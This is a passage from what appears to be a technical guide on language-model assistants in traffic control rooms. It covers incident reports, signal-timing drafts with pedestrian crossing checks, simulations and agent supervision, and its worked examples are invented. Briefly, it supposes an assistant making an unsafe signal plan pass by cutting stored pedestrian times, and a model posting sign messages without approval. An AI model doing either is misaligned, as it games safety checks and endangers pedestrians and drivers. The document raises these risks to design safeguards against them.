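(The false alarms follow from the published accuracy and precision.)

The lane figures may be unreliable. The instructions to the model use 0 for an open lane and 1 for a closed one, but the description of the scoring reverses these codes. If the scoring really used the reversed codes, a model that got every lane right would have scored badly. Tong and colleagues also state that they scored the lane fields only when the model reported a hazard, yet the percentages work out as shares of all 103 images. Both models are now old, so the figures are mostly of historical interest.

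Messages that are correctly formatted but wrong are likely to remain a problem. A message with every 0 and 1 reversed still has a valid format, but it sends drivers into the closed lane. Software that uses the report can also spread the mistake. The experimental signal controller in *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026) uses a language model to identify blocked lanes and gives them zero weight when it chooses the next green. If the wrong lane were in the report, such a controller would ignore the queue in the open lane and keep counting the queue that can't move.

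### Looking up the rest

The assistant may also query a database for facts that nobody has phoned in. TP-GPT, the traffic chatbot with the 80% score mentioned earlier, shows how this can go wrong. In *Traffic Performance GPT (TP-GPT)*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2024) connected GPT-4 to data from more than 8,000 loop detectors on freeways around Seattle. They divided the work among four agents, each a copy of the model. One planned the steps, one wrote the database query, one checked the query, and one put the result into words.

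The researchers then wrote 50 questions, such as whether to use the carpool lane on I-5 now, and sorted the answers into three groups.

| System | Flawless | Ran, but answered imperfectly | Failed to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP-GPT | 40 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 22 | 13 | 15 |

The imperfect answers in the middle column matter most in a control room, because they come without an error message. TP-GPT gave 7 of them in the 47 queries that ran (about 15%), and GPT-4 Turbo gave 13 in 35 (37%).

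TP-GPT's share of flawless outputs fell from 80% to 44% without the division into agents, and to 26% without its traffic-specific instructions. However, the checking agent mainly looked for syntax errors and unreasonable results, so a valid query that returned plausible speeds for the wrong day could pass both checks.

*CHATATC* (Abdulhak, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an air traffic management tool, adapted from GPT-4, that answers questions about past ground delay programs, which hold flights at their departure airport when the destination can't take them all. The tool correctly gave the arrival rate in a past program and the reason for the program. But when asked for the highest maximum delay at San Francisco, it answered 784 minutes, while a manual search found 1,444 minutes.

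Finding the highest value requires comparing every record. The researchers had collected 86,842 records, but the San Francisco version used only 500 of that airport's records, chosen for their length, so the 1,444-minute delay may not have been among them. An ordinary database query would have found it easily. ChatATC also could no longer give exact dates after the researchers added instructions to make its answers more detailed and consistent, although those instructions asked for the date and the records contained it. Agencies should therefore repeat their tests after even a small change in the wording of the instructions.

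Abdulhak and colleagues argue that air traffic managers seldom ask which item is the highest or longest. Road operators might ask, for example, which closure has lasted longest tonight. Keith Button later reported in the magazine *Aerospace America* that ChatATC still sometimes gave wrong answers, and that its developer, Max Li, advised against using it for decisions or safety-critical work. Michael McCormick, a former vice president in the FAA's air traffic organisation, doubted that ChatATC was much needed, because ground delay programs are fairly easy to write.

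### Writing the text

When generative AI drafts a report, its typical error is to invent a detail. In *ChatGPT is on the Horizon* (2023), for example, ChatGPT's analysis of a crash report mentions a semi-truck that was not in the report. In a control room, a similar error could lead operators to call a heavy tow truck from the other side of the county for a crash that involved only two cars.

Newer products still do this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of three commercial tools that write up doctors' consultations. Two of the tools documented physical examinations in telephone consultations, probably because such notes usually include one. Crash reports usually include the numbers of vehicles and injured people, so an assistant may invent those figures too.

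Some systems use two models in sequence. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes one in which an image model writes a description of the scene, and GPT-4 Turbo turns the description into a summary and automatic alerts for the emergency services. If the second model receives only the description, it can't check it against the image, so it may repeat the first model's mistakes in more fluent prose.

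Models can also make calculation errors. In tests of model-written traffic reports, *Scaling Traffic Insights with AI and Language Model-Powered Camera Systems* (2025) found percentages that were slightly off because the model had recalculated them from rounded totals. Ordinary software can do the arithmetic and give the model the result.

### Recommending a response

Some assistants also recommend what the control room should do. *DispatchRAG* (2026) criticises earlier systems for giving this advice as free text not based on any dispatch protocol, which makes the advice hard for an operator to check.

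*Automating the loop in traffic incident management on highway* (Cercola, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compared two designs for the radio rooms of Italian motorways, where operators decide, for example, whether to call the police or close a lane. In the full language-model design, GPT-4o mini received a description of the event, records of similar past events and the relevant parts of a 600-page manual, and chose the actions. In the other design, the language model turned the description into structured data, a conventional optimiser chose the actions, and the model wrote them out in sentences.

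The optimiser works from thousands of incident records. It finds the past situation most similar to the present one, then the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost until the incident is over. The cost of each action is

time the action takes + penalty ÷ number of times operators have taken it in that situation

The penalty equals the average time of an action. If this is 6 minutes, the optimiser adds 2 minutes to an action that operators have taken 3 times and 6 seconds to one they have taken 60 times. It therefore favours quick and customary actions, including any bad habits in the records.

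Cercola and colleagues tested both designs on breakdowns, collisions and other events, with 50 familiar and 50 new events of each kind. Both matched the manual well, though less so on breakdowns. The scoring penalised doing nothing, which can be right because some stopped cars start again by themselves. When the researchers changed details that shouldn't affect the response, the full language-model design was less consistent. They concluded that the design with the optimiser was more reliable.

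This is a fair argument for the optimiser, but consistency doesn't make the advice correct. If the description gives the wrong direction, the optimiser will recommend the same wrong response every time. The score against the manual measures similarity of wording and ignores the order of the actions. As Li and colleagues point out, text similarity doesn't show whether an incident clears sooner. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so a newer model may give a different result. An agency can easily run the same consistency test on a current assistant by changing a detail such as the colour of a car and checking whether the advice changes.

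### A crash report with two planted errors

In this invented example, a trainer wants to find out which errors a control room's checks catch. Route 9 is a freeway with three lanes each way, and its milepost numbers increase towards the north. At 17:42 a caller reports a two-car crash northbound at Exit 14. One person is hurt, and the cars are blocking the right lane. The trainer plants two errors in the assistant's report.

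| Field | Draft | Truth | What can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of call | 17:42 | 17:42 | Timestamp in the dispatch record |
| Location | Exit 14, milepost 24.2 | Exit 14, milepost 22.4 | The agency's map |
| Direction | Northbound | Northbound | Camera or caller |
| Lane blocked | Left | Right | Camera or caller |
| Vehicles | Two cars | Two cars | Camera or caller |
| Injuries | One | One | Caller, or the crew on arrival |

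Software can detect that the exit and milepost in a draft don't match. It looks up Exit 14 on the map, gets milepost 22.4, and flags the 1.8-mile difference from the draft. It can't determine which is wrong, so the operator still has to check the dispatcher's coordinates or the camera. If the milepost is wrong and nobody notices, an ambulance might join the freeway northbound at milepost 23, the nearest entrance to the reported spot. It would then be past the crash and unable to turn round before the next exit.

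The same software doesn't catch a wrong lane, because Route 9 does have a left lane and "left" is a valid entry in the database. A detector might help if it is right beside the crash and measures each lane separately, but half a mile back all three lanes are probably slow. The operator has to check the camera image, and do it carefully. A camera north of the crash that points south faces the oncoming traffic, so the drivers' right lane is on the left of the picture. An assistant that describes the picture could easily name the wrong lane too. If the caller is still on the line, the operator can ask whether the cars are next to the shoulder or the median, which avoids confusing left and right.

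If the error goes unnoticed, the sign tells drivers that the left lane is blocked. They move right, towards the stopped cars.

A wrong direction would have been just as hard for the software to find. A check against the map would rule out "eastbound" on Route 9, which runs north-south, but not a mistaken "southbound". An operator with only a few seconds to review the draft should check the direction, lane and injuries, and leave the time and milepost to the software.

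### Why fluent text hides omissions

Suppose the caller also mentioned fuel running across the road, and the report has no field for it. The assistant writes: "Two cars are blocking the right lane of Route 9 northbound at Exit 14. One person is injured and an ambulance is on its way." The draft is accurate but leaves out the fuel, so nobody calls the fire service, and the tow crew arrives without anything to contain the spill.

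A false statement leaves words on the screen that an operator can compare with the camera. An omission leaves nothing to compare. A person's hurried notes often show where they are incomplete, with a blank box or a question mark, but a fluent paragraph has no visible gap. The operator can check it sentence by sentence, find each one correct, and still miss the fuel. (Experiments on why people accept fluent text come later.)

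The best evidence on how common omissions are comes from medicine. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written consultation notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

A second model may not reliably notice what a draft leaves out. Fox and colleagues tested this with pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error, measuring how often a model rated the flawed note below the correct one. Guessing would give about 0.50. Eight versions of the checker scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the question and taking votes among several answers didn't solve the problem.

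The checker did somewhat better when it first listed the facts in the conversation, then looked for each one in the note. A version that did this in a single request flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 6% of the correct ones. A version that checked each fact separately flagged 25%, with 3% false alarms, and could identify the missing fact. Both missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the fact elsewhere, for example when the findings left out an examination result but the conclusion referred to it.

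People may be better than models at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues mention another study with planted errors, in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This is encouraging, though a doctor reviewing notes is in a different position from an operator with three incidents open. A short list of hazards would help that operator: fuel, fire, people on the road, a dangerous load, fallen power lines. If the assistant has to enter yes, no or unknown for each, a hazard left out of the draft shows up as an "unknown" or as a "no" that the operator can dispute.

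#### When the source is incomplete

Sometimes the assistant never received the information. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 261 machine-written reports on five natural disasters with 121 reports by humanitarian organisations. Two versions of DeepSeek V4 wrote the machine reports from social media posts. Kumar listed 15 topics that professional reports cover, such as casualties and access, and had other models judge how well each report covered them.

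For Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, one judge gave the best machine reports 0.827 out of 1 and the professional human reports 0.821. The difference is too small to be meaningful, and three other judges scored the human reports higher. Still, the machine reports looked about as complete as the human ones in the topics they covered. But in the three disasters with the most data, they contained only 5% to 11% of the numbers in the official reports of the same day.

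Most of those numbers weren't in the posts. An automatic search matched 14% to 20% of them, but when Kumar checked 25 of the matches by hand, only 4 referred to the same thing. The reports needed other sources, so better writing wouldn't have helped. An assistant that gets only the dispatcher's narrative has the same limitation. It can write a report that looks complete before anyone has seen the crash on camera.

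In all five disasters, every judge found that the machine reports also gave the date, issuing organisation and authority less often than the human ones. In a road incident, an operator needs the time and source of each fact to spot old information. Control-room software already has both and can add them automatically, for example "right lane blocked, caller, 17:42".

Kumar also had a model rate the reports from 1 to 10 for qualities such as clarity and usefulness. Higher ratings went with more complete reports for some disasters but not for others, so a general quality score is a poor way to decide which drafts need attention.

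### Review and publication

An agency might also use a second model to look for ordinary factual errors before the operator sees the draft. The scores for additions and alterations suggest this can work, but the checker's explanations can be misleading. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in data taken from published studies and asked a model to find them. It approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed all 40 cells that the researchers had filled by swapping columns or rows, and cited page numbers to support them. Newer models may well do better, but a citation doesn't prove that the source supports the fact, so the operator has to be able to open the call note or camera image and check.

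Publishing an alert can introduce new errors. A road sign has room for only a few words, so the assistant has to shorten the report. It can usually leave out the direction, because everyone who reads the sign is travelling the same way. But if the software sends the same text to a website or phone app, drivers going the other way will think it applies to them. The operator should therefore see each version as the public will see it.

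A correct message also goes out of date. If the tow truck clears Route 9 at 18:05 and the warning is still up at 18:30, drivers slow down or leave the route unnecessarily, and some will take the next warning less seriously. The operator can set an expiry time when approving the message, and the assistant can prompt a new camera check before then. It shouldn't extend the message based on the original call, which by then is almost an hour old.

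## Proposing a signal change and checking it before it goes live

Some drivers avoid the crash on Route 9 by leaving the freeway for Mill Road, the parallel street, so at 17:50 the operator asks the assistant to give Mill Road more green time where it crosses Fifth Street. The assistant collects traffic data and drafts new timings, software checks them, and a simulation may estimate their effect. Then a person confirms the plan, and the control room uploads it to the controller, the computer in the roadside cabinet that runs the lights. Once the diversion ends, the old plan has to be restored.

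In this invented example, the signal runs a 100-second cycle. Mill Road has 58 seconds of green and Fifth Street has 30, and 6 seconds of yellow and all-red follow each green. The assistant proposes moving 12 seconds from Fifth Street to Mill Road, which gives Mill Road 70 seconds and Fifth Street 18. The times still add up to 100, and Mill Road's queue would shrink. But pedestrians crossing Mill Road walk during Fifth Street's green, and 18 seconds is too short for them to cross.

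### Traffic data and the first draft

The assistant needs current counts for both streets. A lane of waiting cars empties at roughly one car every two seconds of green, so the extra 12 seconds let about 6 more cars per lane through on Mill Road in each cycle, or 216 an hour at 36 cycles an hour. Fifth Street's capacity falls by the same amount, from about 540 cars per lane per hour to 324. If 400 cars per lane arrive each hour, the queue in each lane grows by 76 cars an hour, which an assistant with data only for Mill Road would miss.

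Some commercial products cover this stage, including Miovision's signal-data agent, Mateo. Miovision also sells Surtrac, an adaptive system that retimes signals automatically and predates today's language models, so its results don't show whether Mateo's suggestions are right. Independent evidence on Mateo is hard to find. Before relying on Mateo for retiming, an agency would need to know how often its suggestions fail a basic timing check, and whether traffic improved more on streets that used them than on similar streets that kept their old plans.

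Turning a request into exact timings is a separate problem. *Chat2SPaT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for signal phase and timing (SPaT) in which the language model does almost no arithmetic. A signal engineer types a description, such as 31 seconds for north-south through traffic and then 24 seconds for north-south left turns. The model extracts the phase order, the details of each phase and the cycle length. Ordinary scripts then calculate when each light starts and ends.

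The team divided the work this way because models tended to do unrequested calculations and could get them wrong. For example, if the engineer gave a start and an end time, the model might also calculate the duration, so the script now ignores that duration. A more dangerous error involved the pedestrian crossing on the north side of an intersection. Models sometimes chose northbound traffic to run at the same time, probably because both descriptions contain "north", but northbound cars drive straight across that crossing. The model now writes "default" instead, and a script fills in the right traffic movement.

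Wang and colleagues tested the tool on 306 descriptions in English and Chinese, including 26 of invalid plans. Experts had worked out the correct colour of every light for every second, and a plan counted as wrong if even one second was wrong. The best model, GPT-4o, got 91.8% right, so it got about one in 12 wrong. The abstract's figure of over 94% accuracy for both languages comes from GPT-4o in English and another model in Chinese. All four models tested are now old, and current ones should do better.

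The score measures how faithfully the tool follows a description, so even a tool with a perfect score would turn a bad request into a bad plan. Chat2SPaT warns the engineer if conflicting movements have green at the same time or if a Walk signal lasts less than 7 seconds. The draft would pass because Fifth Street's 18 seconds of green leave room for a 7-second Walk, but the published checks don't cover the time a person needs to finish crossing.

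### Is there time to cross?

Mill Road is 72 feet wide, so someone walking at 3.5 feet per second needs 20.6 seconds to cross it. The last person to start may step off the kerb just as the 7-second Walk signal ends, so the crossing needs 27.6 seconds in total. The draft provides 24 seconds, made up of 18 seconds of green and 6 of yellow and all-red. That leaves the last person 17 seconds, enough to walk 59.5 feet. When Mill Road's traffic gets its green, that person is still 12.5 feet from the far kerb, about the width of a traffic lane.

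These numbers come from the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD), which covers American signs, markings and signals. States use the current 2023 edition either directly or with their own changes, as in Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026). The rule on pedestrian intervals, Section 4I.06 in both the national manual and WisDOT's Wisconsin version, keeps the main figures of the 2009 edition. NYSAMPO, an association of New York planning bodies, quotes the older wording in its fact sheet *Timing Traffic Signals to Accommodate Pedestrians*. The Walk signal should last at least 7 seconds, or as little as 4 where there are few pedestrians and they don't need longer. The clearance time that follows should be long enough for someone who left the kerb at the end of Walk, moving at 3.5 feet per second, to reach the far side or a wide enough median.

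The draft would fail even with a 4-second Walk, because 4 + 20.6 is 24.6 seconds, still more than 24. The manual has a second test, for people who walk at 3 feet per second and start 6 feet back from the kerb when Walk begins. They need 26 seconds here, so the draft fails that test too.

In the manual, "should" marks a recommendation, which an engineer can depart from for a good reason. An assistant must not make that judgement, so the agency's software can treat the figure as a fixed limit that only a signal engineer may override.

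Agencies also differ in how much of the yellow and all-red they count towards the pedestrian clearance, so whoever writes the check has to know the agency's convention. FHWA's *Figure 4E-2. Pedestrian Intervals* (2009) shows that this time can count. Colorado's transport department, CDOT (2024), requires a buffer of at least 2 seconds between the end of the flashing hand and the release of conflicting traffic, and the countdown reaches zero when the buffer begins. Fifth Street needs 21.6 seconds of green, or 22 in practice, if the agency counts all 6 seconds of yellow and all-red, and 27.6 if it counts none.

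If Fifth Street had kept 22 seconds of green, the assistant could still have moved 8 seconds to Mill Road. About 396 cars per lane could then have left Fifth Street each hour, nearly all of the 400 arriving.

The check doesn't need a street map, because most American controllers already store the pedestrian times for each phase. At this intersection they might be 7 seconds of Walk and 15 of flashing hand. With the 6 seconds of yellow and all-red, Fifth Street's split has to be at least 28 seconds, and the draft has 24. Comparing the two totals finds the error, as long as the stored times are still right. If the city has widened Mill Road since an engineer entered them, the check will pass splits that are too short for pedestrians to cross.

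### What the controller does with the plan

Suppose nobody runs the check and the plan reaches the cabinet. What happens next depends on the make of the controller and its settings.

Some controllers test a new plan before running it. If a split is shorter than the stored minimum times, the controller reports a fault and runs the signal "free", responding to its own detectors without coordinating with neighbouring signals. Pedestrians still get their full time, but traffic on Mill Road loses its progression from one green to the next during the diversion, when coordination is most useful.

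Other controllers accept the plan and protect the pedestrian times separately. Fifth Street gets its 18 seconds unless someone presses the button. In that case, the controller holds the green until the crossing time ends and starts Mill Road's green about 4 seconds late. It then takes a cycle or more to return to its planned timing. If people cross in every cycle, it may never return to it.

Pedestrians are at risk if the controller runs exactly the times it receives, or if the assistant is also allowed to change the stored pedestrian times. The assistant could then make its plan "valid" by cutting the flashing hand from 15 seconds to 11, and the pedestrian would still be in the road when Mill Road's traffic starts. An agency can prevent this by letting the assistant change the splits but not the pedestrian times, the yellow or the all-red.

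### Errors that fit the rules

Software can easily find the crossing error because it breaks a rule, and the same is true of a mistake in the total. Suppose the assistant takes 12 seconds from Fifth Street but fails to add them to Mill Road. The splits then add up to 88 seconds instead of 100. If the controller runs this shorter cycle while its neighbours stay at 100, the signal soon falls out of step with them.

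Chat2SPaT accepts a plan whose cycle length differs from the original description, because the engineer may have changed it on purpose. That is reasonable for an isolated signal, but on a coordinated street the software should also compare the cycle length with those of the neighbouring signals.

A wrong intersection is harder to catch. Mill Road also crosses Fifth Avenue, half a mile away, where it is only 48 feet wide. If the assistant picks Fifth Avenue by mistake, the software checks the plan against the 20.7 seconds a pedestrian needs there. The plan provides 24, so it passes. Nobody is in danger, but the queue at Fifth Street remains and drivers on Fifth Avenue wait unnecessarily. If the operator had made the request by clicking on a map, the software could have compared the intersection in the draft with the one clicked. It can't do this with a typed request for "Mill and Fifth", which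 could mean either intersection.

A correct draft can also be approved too late. Suppose it is ready at 17:51, but the operator is on the phone and doesn't approve it until 18:10. The tow truck cleared Route 9 at 18:05, so the diversion is ending just as Fifth Street loses green time. Software could refuse any draft more than ten minutes old. It could also check whether the incident is still open in the log, but busy operators may close the entry well after the road is clear. The freeway camera would show sooner that the road has cleared.

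| Error | Can code catch it? | Can the conflict monitor? | Does it need a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time to cross | Yes, from the stored pedestrian times | No | Only to decide on an exception |
| Splits don't add up to the cycle | Yes | No | No |
| Two conflicting greens | Yes, from a list of conflicts | Yes, by forcing the signal to flash | No |
| Yellow too short | Yes | Some newer ones, if it is very short | No |
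| Wrong intersection | Only if the request identifies it exactly | No | Often |
| Diversion already over | Partly, from the log and the draft's age | No | Usually |
| Queue blocks a fire station exit | Only if someone has entered the exit in the data | No | Usually |

The monitor sets the signal to flash only after the bad plan is running, and a flashing signal also causes problems in the evening peak. Software should therefore find conflicting greens before the plan is uploaded.

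### A second model or a fixed rule

Some researchers have a second language model check the first one's work. In *Virtual Traffic Police*, a conventional controller still runs the lights, and a language model changes only some of its settings, mainly how much traffic each lane can carry. In the simulations, the controller kept every green between 15 and 45 seconds, so a bad setting could waste green time but couldn't produce a 5-second green. The model received notes on six past incidents.

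A second model then checked three things: whether the first had understood how the incident affected the road, whether the change had the right direction and size, and whether it applied to the right lanes. In the published algorithm, however, a failed check doesn't stop the change. The controller uses the new settings anyway, and the verdict goes into a database for the next similar incident. (A figure caption describes verified outputs going to the controller, so the paper isn't entirely consistent on this.)

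One simulated incident shows why the timing of the verdict matters. Elderly pedestrians walked at 0.7 metres (2.3 feet) per second, well below the manual's 3.5 feet per second. The table gives the share who got across during the green, with DeepSeek-V3 as the model. Of the two controllers, max-pressure gives green to the movements with the longest queues relative to those downstream, and the other forecasts traffic and picks the timings with the best predicted outcome.

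| Set-up | Max-pressure controller | Forecasting controller |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 29.7% | 18.9% |
| With a model and a basic prompt | 4.1% | 23.0% |
| Full system, first time | 84.5% | 39.9% |
| Full system, second time | 98.6% | 82.9% |

With only a basic prompt, the model made the max-pressure controller perform much worse, although it had information that an elderly person was about to cross. The full system did far better, but with the forecasting controller, six out of ten people still failed to get across the first time. The checker's feedback helped when the same incident happened again, which was too late for the people in the first run. A control room would need the checker's verdict before the change took effect.

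The same system reduced delays after a simulated crash that closed a whole approach. In heavy traffic with the max-pressure controller, delay fell from 306 to 232 seconds per vehicle. All of these results come from one simulated intersection and from models that are now old.

A fixed rule is a simpler safeguard. In *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction*, Shi (2026) proposes a design in which a small forecasting network predicts queues a minute ahead and a conventional controller suggests the next action. A language model accepts, rejects or adjusts the suggestion and explains why. A safety filter then checks the result against limits on green and yellow times and conditions for pedestrians and emergency vehicles. If the result breaks a limit, the filter changes it to the nearest permitted value or goes back to the controller's suggestion. To save time,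 the system calls the language model only when queues or waiting times rise quickly, or when two options score almost the same.

The design is sensible, but there is no evidence yet of how well it works. The abstract reports zero violations after filtering, and a later table gives 4.8% without the filter. Shi calls these results illustrative and plans to replace them with real simulation output in the final version. The current numbers are therefore unsuitable for a vendor's slides or a safety case.

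The filter would also need a better pedestrian rule for Fifth Street. The street's minimum green is 10 seconds, so a green of 18 seconds would pass. Shi's pedestrian example is about not skipping a requested crossing, and it includes no formula for how long the crossing takes.

If an agency adds that formula, the filter could raise the 18 seconds to 22. It should do this before the operator sees the plan. Otherwise the operator approves 18 seconds, the signal runs for 22, and the log contains a plan that never ran.

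Li and colleagues recommend testing three safeguards separately: checking that the output is readable, having a model review it, and checking independently that the action is feasible. They describe a simulated system, iLLM-TSC, that gives its model up to three attempts at a readable answer and uses the ordinary controller's choice if all three fail. This handles garbled output but doesn't catch a readable value that breaks a limit, such as 18 seconds. There is little reason to use a second model to check a limit when one line of arithmetic is enough. A model may be more useful for a vaguer question, such as whether the plan fits the operator's stated reason for requesting it.

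### What a simulation can show

A plan that passes the checks may still make traffic worse. The control room can run the old and new plans in a simulator and compare them, but which plan comes out better depends on what the simulator measures.

In *LLMLight*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023) had language models choose which movements got the next 30-second green, based on how many cars were waiting or approaching. They also trained their own models, called LightGPT, first to imitate GPT-4's decisions and then with feedback from a conventional traffic-control model. The table shows average results from one hour of simulated traffic at 16 intersections in Hangzhou, China. The two CoLight systems are learned controllers without a language model.

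| Controller | Waiting time | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| LightGPT (largest version) | 64.2 s | 330.7 s |
| Advanced-CoLight | 76.6 s | 329.2 s |
| Efficient-CoLight | 61.7 s | 333.3 s |
| Max-pressure | 70.6 s | 347.7 s |
| Fixed timing plan | 72.8 s | 486.7 s |

LightGPT cut waiting by 16% compared with Advanced-CoLight, but the average trip took 1.5 seconds longer, a difference so small that it could easily be noise. Relying on one measure can still mislead. Efficient-CoLight had less waiting than LightGPT, so using it as the baseline would have reversed the waiting result. The fixed plan also had less waiting than Advanced-CoLight, but its trips took more than two and a half minutes longer, so a vendor could make it look good by reporting only waiting time.

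A worse problem for Fifth Street is that the system doesn't account for pedestrians or bicycles, as Lai and colleagues acknowledge. Without pedestrians in the simulation, shortening a side street's green delays only the drivers on that street. The 18-second plan could therefore look like an improvement, and the operator would see a confident forecast of time saved next to the "Approve" button. The simulator should at least include pedestrian calls, and the timing check should come first.

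Lai and colleagues also showed LightGPT's decisions and explanations in five scenarios to four traffic police officers, nine experienced drivers and two AI specialists. All 15 approved of its reasoning. This is mildly encouraging, but approval of five examples is weak evidence that reviewers would notice a wrong one. ChatGPT-3.5, an older model in the same study, wrote in one explanation that giving green to the lanes with the fewest cars would help traffic most.

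*VLMLight* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked at signal control for emergency vehicles. The system turns simulated camera images into written descriptions of each approach, which a language model uses to classify the situation as routine or non-routine. If it is routine, a fast conventional controller picks the next green. Otherwise, for instance when there is an ambulance, three language-model agents take over. The first summarises the traffic for each phase, the second chooses a phase, and the third checks that it is on the list of permitted phases and replaces it if it isn't.

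Li and colleagues report that emergency vehicles in the simulation of an intersection in Songdo, South Korea, waited an average of 7.5 seconds, compared with 22.0 seconds under a learned controller called UniTSA. Ordinary traffic took longer to get through, but Wang and colleagues put the loss in standard conditions at under 1%, which most cities would accept for a faster ambulance. The tests used only ten minutes of recorded traffic from each of three sites, so the loss might be larger in a city with frequent emergency calls or roads near capacity.

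The comparison also leaves out emergency preemption, the usual solution, which many cities already have. The signal detects an approaching ambulance and gives it a green light by a fixed rule. Li and colleagues cite a study in which control programs written by a language model reduced average delay but handled an emergency less well than hand-written preemption. A city should therefore compare a system like VLMLight with its existing preemption.

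### Response times

How fast an assistant has to answer depends on whether it picks the next green or drafts a plan for the next hour.

| System | Time to answer | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| LightGPT, largest version, one intersection | 3.5 s | 5 s between greens, or up to 35 s if it uses older counts |
| LightGPT, largest version, ten intersections at once | 5.3 s | Same |
| GPT-4 in the same system, one intersection | 8.6 s | Same |
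| VLMLight, reasoning about an emergency | 9.4 to 11.5 s | 13 s |

The 5 seconds are the yellow and all-red time in the LLMLight simulations. If the model uses counts taken as the green ends, its response has to arrive within that time or the intersection stays red. VLMLight's 13 seconds are a minimum green of 10 seconds plus 3 seconds of yellow. At its slowest site, the average response arrives about a second and a half before that time runs out.

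These averages don't show how often an answer misses the deadline. Li and colleagues note that nobody has measured this for VLMLight, and that the LightGPT times leave out collecting the data, checking the answer and sending it to the signal. The systems also ran on several powerful processors. Traffic-R1 averaged under 2 seconds in its live pilot, again with no worst-case figure. Newer hardware and models will shorten all these times, but a network fault can still delay an answer, so the controller needs a fallback for when none arrives. The safest is normally to keep running its current plan.

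An operator can't look at a camera, think and press a button in a second and a half, so all of these windows are too short for an operator to act. If an assistant chooses individual greens, the agency has to approve its limits in advance and supervise the system as a whole.

For Mill Road, the model's speed hardly matters, because whether a draft takes 10 seconds or a minute, it then waits 19 minutes for the operator. An agency that wants faster signal changes during incidents would gain more from shortening that wait.

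### Confirmation, upload and rollback

Software should reject any draft that breaks a timing rule before a person sees it. The person then has to decide whether this is the right intersection, whether the diversion is still in effect, and whether there is a local reason not to change the signals on Fifth Street. An operator can answer these questions with a map, a camera and a phone call. Judging whether 22 seconds of green is a good choice takes a signal engineer, and there may not be one at work at six in the evening.

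One way round this is for a signal engineer to design two or three diversion plans for Mill Road in advance and check their crossing times. During an incident, the assistant only suggests which stored plan to run, and the operator confirms the location and that a diversion is needed. A stored plan won't fit the traffic as closely as a new one would, but the assistant can't invent a pedestrian crossing time.

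Uploading can introduce errors of its own. The connection to the cabinet may drop halfway, or five signals on Mill Road may receive the new plan while a sixth keeps the old one. The control-room software should write the new plan to an empty slot in each controller, so that the old one stays intact. It should then read the plan back from each controller and compare it with the approved version before switching all of them together. Even a correct switch disturbs traffic for a few cycles while the signals get into step, so an operator who sees a longer queue in the first five minutes shouldn't conclude that the plan has failed.

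After that, the operator needs to look at Fifth Street as well as Mill Road. If the queue on Fifth Street reaches back to the next intersection, the operator should restore the old plan without needing the assistant's agreement or a new simulation.

The rollback also has to work when everybody is busy. If the approval includes an end time, say 18:40, the signal controller can return to its normal evening plan by itself, even if the link to the control room has failed. The operator can extend the temporary plan after checking the freeway camera again.

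## Supervising an agent that carries out several steps

After the crash on Route 9, the operator had to turn a camera, post sign messages, switch the signals on Mill Road, and later undo all of it. A supervised agent could do all of these steps after a single request, such as "set up the Mill Road diversion", which would save time in the busiest minutes of the shift. But an agent's mistake may already be on a road sign when the operator first sees it, whereas a draft takes effect only after someone approves it.

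*Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* describes an agent that plans a series of tool calls and interprets each result before continuing. Many published traffic agents, including all five listed in *SimSkill* (2026), do this only with simulators, where a mistake means rerunning the simulation.

### The Southwest Research Institute's tests

The Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) builds traffic management software for American states and cities. Between May and September 2024, its engineers connected a language model to three tools. One was a real crash-prediction program called Nostradamus. The other two, for work zones and travel times, were dummies modelled on real data, added to test whether the model could tell similar requests apart.

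The model selected an appropriate tool about 90.3% of the time and took 6.3 seconds on average to respond. SwRI found no hallucinations in any test, which it attributes to the model basing its answers on the tools' output.

Many of the misses occurred because no tool fitted the request, so SwRI expects the score to improve as it adds tools. That seems likely, although more tools also give the model more chances to confuse them. SwRI's summary doesn't give the number of requests, and 28 correct out of 31 would produce the same percentage. Without that number, the hallucination result is also hard to interpret. Even 100 answers without a hallucination would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. An accurate answer from the wrong tool doesn't count as a hallucination, though it can mislead an operator just as badly.

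In a second project, which ran until October 2025, SwRI connected several cooperating agents to a state transportation department's existing traffic management software. The agents can search past incidents, look up documentation and take actions such as displaying a camera feed. SwRI says the system can operate live, but gives no new accuracy figures and doesn't say whether operators have used it on shift. Displaying a feed is a sensible first action to allow, because showing the wrong one wastes only a few seconds of the operator's time.

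### How errors add up

A 90.3% success rate sounds fairly good for one step. If a task needs three steps and each has that chance of success, all three succeed with a probability of

0.903 × 0.903 × 0.903 ≈ 0.74

About one task in four contains at least one wrong tool choice. The chance of completing a task without one is 60% with five steps and 36% with ten.

This calculation assumes that a failure at one step makes a failure at the next neither more nor less likely. In practice, failures probably cluster, because a confusing request can spoil every step. The three-step figure would be 90% if failures always occurred together and 71% if they never overlapped. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that an agent recovers by trying again after an error message.

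SwRI's model dates from 2024, and a current one should choose better. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete ten steps without an error about 90% of the time. That is a big improvement, but an agency may lose much of it if it then gives the agent longer tasks.

### What goes wrong and what prevents it

The agent may pick the wrong tool. For example, it may use the tool that posts a sign message instead of the one that previews it, putting a draft that nobody has read on a freeway sign. The best protection is for the control-room software to give the agent only the tools that the task needs and keep the posting tool locked until the operator confirms. Telling the model never to post without approval is much weaker, because the model may not follow the instruction.

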